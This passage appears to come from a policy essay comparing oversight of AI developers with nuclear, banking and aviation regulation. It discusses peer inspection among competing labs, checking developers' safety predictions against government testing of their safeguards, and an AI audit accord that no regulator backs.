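The small number of AI companies makes inspectors like the NRC's affordable, as supporters of continuous supervision argue, but it also makes a body like INPO harder to build. When one nuclear company lent an engineer to inspect another's plant, the engineer learned little that could hurt the plant's owner commercially. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see a direct competitor's secrets. An AI body would also have only a handful of member companies, so it could borrow few people who didn't work for a direct competitor of the company being inspected.

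Measurement is a bigger difficulty. Behn and colleagues could show that banks understated risk because defaults are easy to observe and thousands of firms borrow money. Nobody can count AI-assisted biological attacks in the same way. But an agency could compare a developer's predictions with the agency's own test results on questions that do have clear answers. Suppose a developer predicts that its safeguards will withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and government testers defeat them in six. One such miss may be an accident, but if the company is too optimistic about five models in a row, the agency has evidence of how far to discount its advice. The agency could delegate more to developers whose predictions proved accurate, much as the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates after comparing results. A good record on safeguards would still be weak evidence of how well the company can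 judge an entirely new danger.

AI developers have some interest in preventing one another's accidents. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 led OpenAI to limit a launch, and a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all. But unlike the nuclear companies, AI developers compete for the same customers, so a smaller accident might send one developer's customers to another. People may also be unable to tell which model helped an attacker, in which case the careless company might escape blame.

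INPO also had the NRC's backing from the start. The White House accord resembles INPO in some ways, but no regulator backs it, so a company could ignore its auditor, as Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO, without breaking the law.
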